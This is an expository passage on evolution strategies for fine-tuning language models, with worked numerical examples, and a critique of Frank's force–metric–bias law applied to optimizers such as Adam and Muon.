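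The average in the last step is the covariance between score and position, apart from a scale factor. Several recent studies set α to half of σ. The centre then moves by exactly the selection term of a population in which each variant has a relative fitness of 1 + Z/2. A variant that scores one standard deviation above the average has a relative fitness of 1.5, and one that scores more than two standard deviations below it has a negative fitness, which is impossible for an organism.

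### Why the covariance is a gradient

Slope times variance gives the covariance in any population, but the slope is normally just that of the best-fitting line. If the variants follow a bell curve, it is also the average gradient:

Cov(U, θ) = Σ E(∇U).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the variants, not a sum.

To prove this for one parameter, let the variants have mean μ, variance v and density p. The density of a bell curve satisfies dp/dθ = −(θ − μ)p/v, so (θ − μ)p = −v dp/dθ. Therefore

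Cov(U, θ) = ∫ U(θ − μ)p dθ

= −v ∫ U(dp/dθ) dθ

= v ∫ (dU/dθ)p dθ = v E(dU/dθ).

The last line follows from integration by parts, provided U grows slowly enough that Up vanishes far from the mean. With many parameters, (θ − μ)p = −Σ∇p, and the same steps give the general formula. The result is a form of Stein's lemma and is closely related to the identity behind policy gradients, with parameter vectors in place of actions.

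Suppose U = −θ², the centre is at 1 and the variance is 0.01. The average slope is −2, so the covariance is 0.01 × −2 = −0.02, and the centre moves towards the peak at 0. Two equally weighted variants at 0.9 and 1.1 give the same covariance without calculus. Their variance is 0.01, their scores are −0.81 and −1.21, and their average score is −1.01, so the covariance is ½(0.2 × −0.1) + ½(−0.2 × 0.1) = −0.02.

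The method also works on scores that have no useful slope. Suppose a variant scores 1 if θ is above 1.1 and 0 otherwise. The slope at the centre is zero, so gradient descent does not move. But about 16% of the variants score 1, all of them above the centre, and the covariance is 0.024. The score can also depend on a comparison of separate outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to train a model on the relation between its answer to a question and its separate statement about whether it knows the answer.

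### Where the variance comes from

The covariance matrix determines how far the centre moves in each direction, and engineers can choose it. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) adjusts the matrix as it runs. According to Frank, the program ranks the variants by score, moves the centre towards a weighted average of the best ones, and blends their spread into the matrix. The variance grows in directions where the surface is nearly straight and shrinks where it bends sharply.

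Suppose the score is −(x²/2 + 50y²) and the centre is at x = 1, y = 1. The slopes there are −1 in x and −100 in y, so if the variants have equal variance in both directions, the centre moves 100 times as far in y as in x. If the variance in y is a hundredth of the variance in x, the centre moves equally far in both directions, straight towards the peak.

Natural evolution strategies, which Daan Wierstra and colleagues developed from 2008, instead improve the bell curve's own parameters by following the natural gradient of the average score. The Fisher–Rao metric for the mean of a bell curve is the inverse of Σ, so the natural gradient for the mean is Σ E(∇U). By the identity above, this equals Cov(U, θ), the covariance in Robertson's theorem.

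A full covariance matrix, like the Fisher matrix, is far too big for a large network. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that used CMA-ES on language models, but only on 325 parameters in one case and at most 1,600 in another. Their own method gives every parameter the same fixed variance.

In nature, selection reduces the variance it depends on. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1, and fitness is proportional to e^(−θ²/2), which peaks at 0. Without mutation, three rounds of selection reduce the mean to 2, 1.33 and 1, as the variance falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. An engineer who redraws the variants with a variance of 1 after each round gets means of 2, 1 and 0.5. Mutation can restore a natural population's variance, but Grimmer points out that the fitness landscape does not guide it, whereas CMA-ES generates new variants preferentially in directions that worked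 before.

### Training language models

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues applied evolution strategies to deep neural networks and roughly matched reinforcement learning on control tasks and video games. Their method is easy to run across many computers, which need to exchange little more than scores because each can rebuild the others' random numbers from a shared seed. Qiu and colleagues say that this and other early studies used populations of 10,000 or more variants, but *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives Salimans's maximum as 1,440.

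The networks in these early studies had at most a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 variants per step. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in the television game *Countdown*. The table compares their accuracy after this fine-tuning, in per cent, with the best result from two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO.

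| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Later comparisons found smaller differences. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, again with 30 variants. After 100 steps the evolution strategy was nearly 7 percentage points behind GRPO on chemistry questions, but after 300 steps it was ahead on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. On Countdown it reached 78.6% and GRPO 74.5%, so the larger gaps in the first study may partly reflect the choice of models or GRPO settings.

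Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO and an evolution strategy using the same amount of computation for each. GRPO was better at getting an answer right on the first attempt (pass@1), and the evolution strategy was better at finding at least one right answer in many attempts. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics raised its average pass@1 on six test sets from 44.1% to 47.1% with GRPO and to 45.9% with the evolution strategy. Its pass@32, which allows 32 attempts, fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO but rose to 80.4% with the evolution strategy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the evolution strategy slightly lowered pass@1 and left pass@32 almost unchanged.

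Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with EGGROLL. Randomly changing every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix ordinarily takes 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead generate the changes by multiplying a random column by a random row, which takes 8,192. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%, in a setting where GRPO needed too much memory to run.

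They used up to 1,048,576 variants per step to train a small language model from scratch. The model predicted text better than a conventionally trained network with the same number and width of layers, but training it took about 180 times as many hours of computing.

### The cost of random directions

Nearly all of each random step is perpendicular to the gradient. A list of d random numbers has a length of about √d, but its component along the gradient is typically about 1. Averaging over N variants preserves that component and divides the rest by √N. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that with 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, the centre moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit along the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) derive an equivalent formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*. When the score is locally linear,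 the squared error of the estimated gradient is (d + 1)/N times the gradient's squared length.

This movement is harmless in directions where the score is flat. If the variants are close to the centre and the scores have no noise of their own, the average gain from a step is approximately

α|∇U| − α²C/(2N),

where C is the total downward curvature over all directions. Suppose α is 0.1, the gradient has length 1, and 100 directions have a curvature of 1 while the rest are flat. With 30 variants the gain is 0.083, and with 300 it is 0.098, so the extra variants add little. If 10,000 directions are curved, 30 variants make the score worse, and any progress requires more than 500. Billions of additional flat directions would not change these numbers.

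Language models seem closer to the first case. Dailey and colleagues found that the improvement per step levelled off at about 30 variants for a 7-billion-parameter model learning small Sudoku puzzles. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer variants, although they tested only models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Hyper-ES* (2026) proposes limiting the search to a few directions already known to matter for the task.

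The wasted movement still accumulates, much as genetic drift does in traits that don't affect fitness. Hoy and colleagues predict a squared distance of α²dT/N from the starting weights for a pure random walk of T steps. With their settings, the predicted distance after 100 steps on the first task is about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. GRPO moved the weights by 1.0.

Directions that are flat for one task may matter for another. After Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Ba and colleagues found that models generally kept their abilities outside the training task, and suggest that an earlier report of severe forgetting reflected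 overfitting to a small training set. It is still unclear how much forgetting to expect.

### When every variant is worse than the centre

Dailey and colleagues noticed that the centre often kept improving even when all 30 variants scored below it. Suppose the score is minus half the squared distance from a peak, with 10,000 parameters and a centre 1 unit away. The centre scores −0.5. With σ = 0.01, the variants average about −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.012, so practically none of them scores close to the centre. But the variants are all nearly the same distance from the centre, so they lose about the same amount, and this shared loss doesn't affect the covariance. The remaining differences in score show which way the peak lies, and small enough steps will improve the centre.

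Rechenberg's original method would make no progress here, because the parent would win every comparison. In a population of clones that included the centre, the centre's type would take over. The evolution strategy progresses because the program excludes the centre from the competition and then moves it to a new position that no variant occupied.

Making the variations smaller let more of the variants score higher than the centre, but it slowed training because small irregularities in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions. Moving towards only the best of the 30 variants also worked less well than averaging over all of them.

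### Climbing a smoothed surface

With unlimited variants, an evolution strategy would follow the gradient of a smoothed surface, whose height at each point is the average score of variants around that point. This gradient generally differs from the exact gradient at the centre. For U = −θ², smoothing lowers the surface by the same amount everywhere, so the slope is unchanged. For U = θ³, with a centre at 1 and a variance of 0.01, the exact slope is 3 and the smoothed slope is 3.03.

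Small differences like this can add up over many parameters. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the smoothed gradient approaches the exact gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit for some cubic scores.

EGGROLL introduces another error. Its variants don't follow a bell curve, so the covariance–gradient identity no longer holds exactly. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a score function on which EGGROLL's average step moves away from a peak. In small blocks of a real language model, though, the average step pointed almost exactly along the true gradient.

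Smoothing can also change which peak is highest. Suppose one bell-shaped peak has a height of 2 and a width of 0.1, and another has a height of 1 and a width of 1. With σ = 0.01, the smoothed heights are 1.99 and 1.00. With σ = 0.3, they are 0.63 and 0.96, because most variants around the narrow peak fall outside it. The method still climbs locally and may never reach the higher peak, but a large σ makes it favour regions where neighbouring parameters also do well. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which networks trained this way tolerated random changes to their parameters better than networks trained with a conventional estimate of the gradient.

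Grimmer describes a similar result, which biologists call "survival of the flattest", from simulations of digital organisms. When mutation rates are high, types whose mutants also do well can displace types with a higher peak fitness.

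## Frank's force, metric and bias law, 2012 to 2025

An evolution strategy moves its centre by a slope multiplied by a variance, while gradient descent moves a single list of parameters by a slope multiplied by a learning rate. Frank's 2025 paper puts both into one formula, the force–metric–bias (FMB) law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Frank's law gives the change in a system's parameters as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales it. The bias b covers movement that doesn't come from the force, and ξ is random noise. Frank reached this formula after more than a decade of rewriting the Price equation in the terms of other sciences.

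### From selection to forces

In 2012 Frank worked mainly with the Price equation in the form Δq·θ + q′·Δθ, which expresses selection as a relation between two lists of numbers, whatever the numbers describe. In 2025 he gave a more ambitious version of his argument that the equation shows which details don't matter.

In the eighteenth century, Jean d'Alembert rewrote Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, as a balance between a direct force and an "inertial" one. When a car speeds up, the seat pushes the driver forwards and the driver feels thrown backwards. The two forces cancel when measured from inside the car, where the driver stays still. Frank (2015), in *d'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations*, treated selection as the direct force and the changing standard of comparison as the inertial one. He wanted to defend Fisher's split of the change in fitness,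 which Price and Ewens had both thought of little value.

The balance appears when the trait in the Price equation is relative fitness. Relative fitness always averages one, so its average cannot change:

Δq·w + q′·Δw = 0.

For the plants, the first term is 0.375. In the second round the tall plants still leave four offspring each, but the average has risen from 2 to 2.75, so their relative fitness falls from 2 to 1.45. The relative fitness of the middling plants falls from 1 to 0.73, and that of the short plants from 0.5 to 0.36. Weighted by the new frequencies, these changes add up to −0.375. The same happens in the mechanic's example, where a second knock multiplies the probability of two worn bearings by 1.45 instead of 2.

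However, the second term would be −0.375 whatever happened next, even if the weather changed and the scores in the second round were 4, 2 and 1. A physicist who knows a body's mass and the force on it can use d'Alembert's balance to calculate its acceleration. But Frank defines the force on a type as the proportional change in its frequency, so the balance cannot predict that change.

*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) credits Frank with showing that the Price equation is equivalent to d'Alembert's principle. His companion paper, *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), calls the relation an analogy, which is more accurate. The balance also fails for most traits. For example, the plants' average height rises by 0.5 with nothing to cancel it. Frank calls such cases nonconservative. He acknowledges that the line between direct and inertial forces is partly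 arbitrary.

In *The Price equation program*, Frank (2018) extended the comparison to thermodynamics. A central result of thermodynamics is that probabilities often fall exponentially with energy. If a particle can have 0, 1 or 2 units of energy and the average is 4/7, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, each half the one before. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had derived the exponential form by finding the most spread-out distribution with a given average.

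Frank tries to derive it from a constraint on how much the average of a trait z changes. He writes this constraint as

log q′ = log k − λz,

where k and λ are constants. But this condition is much stronger than a fixed change in the average. The plants' average height rises by a fixed 0.5, yet their new frequencies of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 don't fit the formula for any k and λ. The exponential shape therefore comes from the way Frank writes the constraint.

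His second derivation starts from the fact that adding a constant to every trait value leaves the Price equation unchanged. This is true for every distribution, so to derive the exponential one, Frank also has to assume that the distribution keeps its shape when the values shift. He described his claims of universal structure at the time as "conjectures that deserve further study".

Frank then gave a shorter statement in *Simple unity among the fundamental equations of science*, a 2019 preprint published in a journal in 2020. He argues that the recurrence of Fisher information and similar measures does not make information the underlying subject of all the sciences that use them. He also explains that he equates force with frequency change to blur the distinction between external causes and internal effects. This makes formulas from different fields easier to compare, but the comparison then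 can't show what causes what.

### Deriving the law

The 2025 derivation starts from a population of alternative parameter vectors, each with a frequency q, and rewrites the two terms of the Price equation in turn. For a single parameter, Frank fits a straight line to relative fitness by least squares:

w = constant + fθ + error.

The constant doesn't vary and the error is uncorrelated with θ, so neither contributes to the covariance. The selection term is therefore

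Cov(w, θ) = f Var(θ) = Mf.

For the plants, the variance of 0.6875 times the slope of 0.727 gives 0.5, as before.

With several parameters, M is their covariance matrix and f is a list of slopes, each measuring how fitness varies with one parameter when the others stay the same. Suppose height and leaf width each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5 between them. If relative fitness rises by 0.2 per centimetre of height and doesn't depend on leaf width, then Mf is (0.2, 0.1). Average leaf width increases too, because taller plants tend to have wider leaves. Evolutionary biologists call this formula for the change in average traits the Lande equation.

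For the transmission term, Frank fits a second line, this time to the changes in the parameter:

w = constant + βΔθ + error.

Since w averages one, E(wΔθ) equals Cov(w, Δθ) + E(Δθ), and so

E(wΔθ) = Cβ + γ = b.

C is the variance of the changes, or their covariance matrix if there are several parameters, and γ is the average change. In the earlier case where only the tall lineage shrank, by 0.1 centimetres, γ is −0.025, C is 0.001875 and β is −13.3. Cβ is then −0.025, and b equals the transmission term from the first section, −0.05. Adding Mf to b gives the total rise of 0.45.

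Frank calls β the slope of performance with respect to the biased changes, but it need not measure the effect of those changes on performance. The value of −13.3 is negative because the tall plants, which left more offspring anyway, were the ones that shrank, not because shrinking helped them.

The noise term averages zero. Frank usually writes it as ξ = √D ε, where ε is a list of standard random numbers and D sets the size of the noise in each direction. The Price equation is already exact without it. If w describes the actual changes in frequency, including those due to luck, then Mf + b is the whole change and ξ is zero. Noise needs a separate term only if Mf and b are averages over possible outcomes, as in Gardner's definition of fitness. If the expected rise is 0.5 centimetres and hail on some of the tall plants limits it to 0.42, ξ is −0.08 centimetres for that year.

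### From a population to one vector

Frank offers two arguments for applying the law to a method that keeps only one parameter vector. One uses the limit in which the variants in a population become arbitrarily close. The network with one parameter, at 0.75 with a gradient of 1.25, can illustrate this limit with two equally common variants, one on each side of 0.75, that reproduce in proportion to e^U so that fitness is always positive.

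| Distance of each variant from 0.75 | Variance, M | Slope, f | Movement, Mf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.109 | 0.277 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.244 | 0.0124 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.250 | 0.000125 |

The slope approaches the gradient, as Frank says, but the variance approaches zero and so does the movement. Stronger selection wouldn't help, because changing frequencies can't move the average beyond the best variant. But if something restored the variance to 0.0001 after every round, 4,000 rounds of selection would move the parameter by about 0.41. A single training step would then correspond to thousands of generations, with a constant supply of new variants from outside.

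Frank acknowledges that the variances vanish in the limit, and says that other kinds of geometric curvature then serve as the metric. But taking the limit doesn't produce that curvature, and the network's metric of 0.4 is still the learning rate the engineer chose.

Frank also argues that M, f, b and the noise are sufficient to calculate how far the parameter vector moves, so knowing the frequencies as well would not change the answer. He concludes that the same law describes a population and a single vector, whether the values come from frequencies or from calculus.

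The arithmetic is right but establishes very little. The plants' 0.6875 × 0.727 and the network's 0.4 × 1.25 both come to 0.5, and that product alone is enough to calculate the change. By that standard, M and f are also unnecessary detail. The argument also covers only one step. The plants' variance in the next two rounds, 0.688 and then 0.413, follows from their frequencies and offspring numbers, while the engineer sets the network's next M. The source of M therefore matters for predicting the second step.

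Frank's derivation, applied literally to a single vector, gives M = 0 and C = 0. The whole step of 0.5 is then the bias γ, just as it was all transmission when the network counted as a population of one. Writing the step as Mf instead requires replacing the variance of zero with the learning rate of 0.4. Near the end of the paper, Frank describes this as "substituting chosen or alternatively calculated values". He also notes that for single vectors, the components of bias "lose their statistical meaning".

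The law is therefore derived for populations. Slopes become gradients in a limit, but in a method that updates a single vector, the metric is simply substituted for the covariance matrix. One can always imagine a population whose covariance matrix equals the engineer's M, provided M is positive definite, meaning that Mf always points within 90 degrees of f. For the network, two variants at about 0.12 and 1.38 would have a variance of 0.4, but the network never scored them. Selection between them under the same rule would have given a slope of 1.04 and a movement of 0.42, which is less than the network's actual step.

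### Local methods and population methods

Frank arranges learning methods by how much of the performance surface they use to calculate the metric M, force f and bias b. A local method uses only the slope and curvature at its current position, while natural selection averages over a population. He places Amari's natural gradient between them because it takes its slope from one point and its metric from a distribution. Some optimizers use a record of their recent steps in place of a population.

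Averaging the slope over a range of variants can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose performance is −θ²/2 + 0.1 cos(20θ), a broad hill with its top at 0 and small ripples on its sides. At θ = 0.9 the slope is +0.60, because the ripple there rises away from the top, and a method that used only this slope would move in that direction. Averaged over a normal distribution of variants centred at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the slope is −0.90, which leads towards the top.

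Frank also calls stochastic gradient descent a quasi-population method, because it averages the slopes from a batch of examples. But all those slopes are taken at the same parameter vector. A batch of 100 photographs gives slopes at one point on 100 different surfaces, whereas 100 variants would sample 100 points on one surface. Averaging over photographs would not remove a ripple that most of their surfaces share. He argues more convincingly that when noise is large compared with the gradient, the parameters wander around a region and visit many positions over time. Even then, the positions come one after another and don't compete for shares of a population.

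### Three ways to read the same equation

A step has a starting state, a rule for change and a final state, and any two of these give the third. In 2012 Frank distinguished two readings of a step. In the inductive reading, one infers the rule from the two states, as the botanist did. In the deductive reading, one calculates the final state from the starting state and the rule, as the mechanic did and as an engineer does with a loss function. The 2025 paper adds a descriptive reading, in which w = q′/q is only a definition and not evidence about causes.

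The role of M depends on how the equation is used. In the descriptive reading, M is the population's covariance matrix, and Mf equals the selection term by definition. A biologist who reads the equation inductively has to measure M, while an engineer can choose it and ask which M would work best. The formula that is true by definition in the descriptive reading becomes a recommendation for the engineer, so it needs a separate argument.

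In his account of the inductive reading, Frank also mistakenly states that the gain from selection, f·Mf, is the squared Fisher–Rao length of the step. f·Mf is the variance of the fitted line's values, while the squared length is the variance of relative fitness itself, so they are equal only if the line fits perfectly. The difference is small for the plants, where f·Mf is 0.364 and the squared length is 0.375. But if plants of medium height did best and the slope were zero, f·Mf would be zero even though selection had changed the frequencies a great deal.

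### Why inverse curvature is often a good metric

Frank recommends choosing M to be the inverse of the surface's curvature, so that steps are long where the surface is nearly straight and short where it bends sharply. His argument approximates the gain from a small step by a slope and a curvature:

ΔU ≈ fΔθ + ½H(Δθ)².

H is the second derivative of performance, which is negative where the surface bends downwards. The gain is then largest at

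Δθ = f/(−H),

so M is 1/(−H). For the network, H is −1, so M is 1 and the step is 1.25. That takes the parameter from 0.75 exactly to its best value of 2. With several parameters, H becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and the same calculation gives Newton's method.

The benefit is clearest when the curvature differs between directions. On the surface from the CMA-ES example, −(x²/2 + 50y²), again starting from x = 1 and y = 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 brings y to its peak value in one step but covers only 1% of the distance in x. A rate above 0.02 makes y overshoot by more at each step. Newton's method divides the slope in x by 1 and the slope in y by 100, and reaches the peak in one step.

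This works so well because the surface is exactly quadratic and bends downwards in every direction. The method can fail on other surfaces. For example, a bell-shaped peak with height e^(−θ²/2) bends upwards at θ = 2, and the formula moves the parameter from there to 2.67, away from the peak. Frank states that the surface must bend downwards and notes that algorithms typically modify a matrix that isn't positive definite or use another metric.

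He also proposes using the Fisher information matrix to average the curvature over a region. He assigns each possible vector a probability proportional to e^(bU), where the constant b controls how strongly the probabilities favour high performance. The Fisher matrix is then proportional to minus the average Hessian, and it is always positive semidefinite.

Frank states that U must have a finite maximum and be twice differentiable. The weights must also have a finite total. The bell-shaped peak doesn't meet this condition if θ can be any number, because the weights level off at one far from the peak instead of falling towards zero.

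According to Frank, a Fisher step typically points in a better direction for reaching the highest peak. But a positive definite metric can't turn an uphill step into a downhill one, and with one parameter it changes only the step's length. At θ = 0.9 on the rippled hill, a Fisher step that used the local slope would still lead away from the top. Frank acknowledges that the Fisher metric isn't always the best choice, and that a local estimate may work better or take less computation.

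Frank also describes natural selection's covariance matrix as an inverse curvature, but of the population's own distribution, whereas Newton's method uses the curvature of performance. The logarithm of a bell curve with variance v has a second derivative of −1/v, so the variance is the inverse curvature. The plants' offspring numbers follow the curve U = 1 + ½θ + ½θ², which bends upwards. At the average height of 0.75, Newton's method would lower the height by 1.25, to the bottom of the curve, while selection raised it by 0.5.

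The two curvatures can become related if selection acts on the same population for long enough. Suppose traits follow a bell curve and the logarithm of fitness is quadratic with a fixed peak. After many rounds of selection without mutation, a direction with four times the curvature of another has about a quarter of its variance, which matches the inverse-curvature rule. But if mutation adds the same small amount of variance to each trait in every generation, the more curved direction's variance settles at about half of the other's.

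### What could count for or against the law

Frank writes, "This law is not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure". No observed step could contradict it. If a step points less than 90 degrees away from the slope f, some positive definite metric M turns f into that step. For example, the matrix with rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1) turns a slope of (1, 1) into a step of (3, −1). If the step points 90 degrees or more away from f, the bias b can account for the difference.

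The split isn't unique either. The network's step of 0.5 can be written as 0.4 × 1.25 with no bias or as 1 × 1.25 with a bias of −0.75, so two people could agree on every number in a training run and still disagree about its force, metric and bias.

The formula becomes testable when someone fixes its terms before seeing the result. Biologists can do this by measuring the covariances and slopes in one generation and using Mf to predict the average traits in the next. As with the breeder's equation, a wrong prediction would be evidence against the assumptions about inheritance, not against the identity.

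Frank's broader claims about learning can also be tested against evidence. He wrote in the preprint that any learning algorithm has to balance improvement in performance against a penalty for distance moved, but changed "any" to "many" in the published version. He also writes that the metric is typically an inverse curvature, which one can check for each algorithm. Each metric that depends on something else, such as the size of recent gradients, weakens that generalization.

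The most useful evidence would be a method discovered through the comparison. Frank suggests that computational methods for estimating curvature may help explain evolution. He also thinks that the resemblance between common optimizers and Kalman filters, which track a changing system from noisy measurements, may lead to improvements in both. He tests neither idea in the 2025 paper. An optimizer designed using the comparison would have to beat existing ones on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, and its designer would have to show that the borrowed part caused the improvement.

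## Optimizers written as force, metric and bias

Frank supports his law by identifying the metric, force and bias in each of the optimizers that engineers use. The examples here use a parameter at θ = 1, where the slope of performance is 2, and a learning rate η of 0.1. Performance is again minus the loss, so a positive slope means that raising the parameter reduces the loss.

### Five optimizers

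For gradient descent, M is the learning rate of 0.1, f is 2, there is no bias, and the step is 0.2.

Newton's method divides each slope by the curvature, because one learning rate rarely suits every direction. If the slope is 2 and the second derivative of performance is −8, the metric M is 1/8 and the step is 2/8 = 0.25. Second derivatives take a lot of computation when there are many parameters, so quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS estimate them from successive slopes. If a move of 0.1 reduces the slope from 2 to 1.2, the second derivative is about (1.2 − 2)/0.1 = −8.

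Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero, because networks with very large weights often fit noise in their training data. The step is η(f − λθ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ = 0.05, the step is 0.2 − 0.005 = 0.195. Frank puts the −0.005 in γ, the part of the bias that is independent of performance.

Boris Polyak introduced momentum in 1964 to speed up convergence. In the version Frank uses, the step follows a running average of slopes:

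m = (1 − u) × current slope + u × previous average.

When the slope keeps switching between 2 and −2, as happens across a narrow valley, the average with u = 0.9 swings only between about 0.1 and −0.1. Averaging does not shrink a slope that keeps its sign. If the previous average is 1 and the current slope is 2, the new average is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 and the step is 0.11. Frank counts the 0.02 from the current slope as force and the remaining 0.09 as bias, again in γ.

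Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, also keeps a running average v of the squared slopes and divides the momentum step by √v, so parameters with large or noisy slopes take smaller steps. If v is 4, the usual Adam step is 0.11/2 = 0.055. Frank's version has M = η/√v = 0.05, which gives a force part of 0.1. For the bias part, he sets γ = 0, C = M and β = 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9, which gives 0.45.

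| | M | f | Bias | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Newton's method | 0.125 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 2 | γ = −0.005 | 0.195 |
| Polyak momentum | 0.01 | 2 | γ = 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Adam, in Frank's version | 0.05 | 2 | Cβ = 0.45 | 0.55 |

### Do the labels mean anything?

The last step in the table is ten times the usual Adam step because Frank's algebra includes an extra factor of 1/(1 − u). Adam has a similar factor, since its average starts at zero and the program divides it by 1 − uᵗ at step t to compensate. But that factor falls from ten at the first step to almost exactly one after 50 steps. Choosing M = η(1 − u)/√v would remove the error. The slip is minor, but the size of the step is part of what M is supposed to describe.

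The placement of momentum is harder to defend. Frank puts past slopes into γ for Polyak's method, where he says they are not associated with performance, but puts the same slopes into Cβ for Adam, where β is supposed to be a slope of performance. One could just as well write Polyak's 0.09 as Cβ, with C = 0.01 and β = 9. The two parts of the bias are measurable and different in a population, but there is no way to tell them apart with a single vector.

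Calling momentum "bias" is also misleading. If the slope stays at 2, the average rises to 2 and the step rises to 0.2, the same as in gradient descent. Frank's scheme then classes 0.18 of that step as bias, although the whole step comes from slopes of performance.

Treating weight decay as force or as bias is a design decision that can change the step. It makes no difference in gradient descent, where subtracting ½λθ² from performance lowers the slope to 1.95 and gives the same step of 0.195 with no bias. But if the same term is subtracted when training with Adam, Adam divides the decay by √v too, which roughly halves it, to 0.0025. AdamW, a widely used variant, applies the decay separately and keeps the full 0.005.

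Frank acknowledges that Adam's metric is a mixture of the slope's size and its noise, not inverse curvature. Where the slope is constant, the curvature is zero, so Newton's method gives no finite step, while Adam moves by about the learning rate whether the slope is 100 or 0.01. His generalization that the metric is typically inverse curvature therefore fails for one of the most widely used optimizers.

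Because b can absorb whatever Mf leaves over, the formula excludes an optimizer only if we add a rule. Frank adopts none of the following three. Requiring b to be zero would exclude momentum. With a current slope of −2 and a previous average of 1, momentum moves the parameter by +0.07, and no positive M turns −2 into +0.07. Requiring M to be independent of the current slope would exclude Adam, because v includes that slope. Requiring M to be inverse curvature would exclude gradient descent.

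### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a useful test because Frank doesn't discuss it. It treats the weights between two layers as a matrix instead of a list. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. As *NorMuon* (2025) describes the procedure, Muon adds the current gradient G to a decaying total of past gradients, B, giving B′ = μB + G. It then replaces B′ with the nearest matrix whose singular values are all one, and moves the weights by that matrix times the learning rate. If B′ has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, both numbers become 1, so the weak direction gets as large a step as the strong one.

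The replacement matrix is (B′B′ᵀ)^(−1/2)B′, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which makes the translation easy:

M = η(B′B′ᵀ)^(−1/2), f = G, b = μMB.

In the example, with η = 0.1, the diagonal entries of M are 0.033 and 1. So Muon fits the force, metric and bias form, but its M is neither a curvature nor a variance. If every gradient doubles, M halves and the step stays the same.

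*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) repeats the usual justification for Muon, that it is steepest descent under the spectral norm. This norm is the largest factor by which a step can stretch any input. In the example, Muon's step gains 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 with the norm limited to 1, while the ordinary gradient, scaled to the same limit, gains 3.003. Frank's argument for a metric assumes that a matrix gives the squared length of a step. No single matrix does this for the spectral norm, so M has to change with the gradient itself.

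The formula also doesn't help with the main design choice, whether to combine past gradients before or after equalizing the singular values, because both orders can be written as Mf + b. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that combining first works better. The order can matter even for a single number, where equalizing means keeping only the sign. If the gradients are 10, −1, −1 and −1, combining first moves up because their average is positive, while equalizing first moves down because three of the four signs are negative.

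Muon's weight decay pulls the weights towards a prior value, and *MuonAll* (2025) cites a proof that it also implicitly limits their spectral norm. Each step adds at most η to the norm while decay removes ηλ times the norm, so with λ = 0.05 the two balance at a norm of 20, however strong the gradients are. In plain gradient descent, a stronger gradient can always push the weights further.

Muon is probably the clearest recent improvement on AdamW for large language models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites earlier work in which Muon reached comparable performance with about half the training computation, and the AliceAI developers used it for their final training run. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) lists Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5 among the models trained with Muon. The idea behind Muon came from work on matrices and preceded Frank's law.

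### Starting from an evolving population

Grimmer calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative", because it labels an optimizer's parts without showing what evolutionary process could produce them. He starts instead with a population of asexual organisms whose genes are the parameters. Blind mutation adds the same variance to every gene in each generation. He then follows one group of organisms whose gene values form a bell curve with variance V.

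If the logarithm of fitness is roughly quadratic around the group, selection turns one bell curve into another and moves its mean by

Δθ = (V⁻¹ − H)⁻¹f,

where f and H are the slope and second derivative of log fitness. Engineers know this as a damped Newton step. Suppose log fitness equals performance for the one-parameter network, so that f is 1.25 and H is −1 at θ = 0.75. A group with a variance of 0.4 then moves by 1.25/3.5 = 0.357. When V is very small, the step is close to Vf, which is gradient descent with the group's variance as the learning rate.

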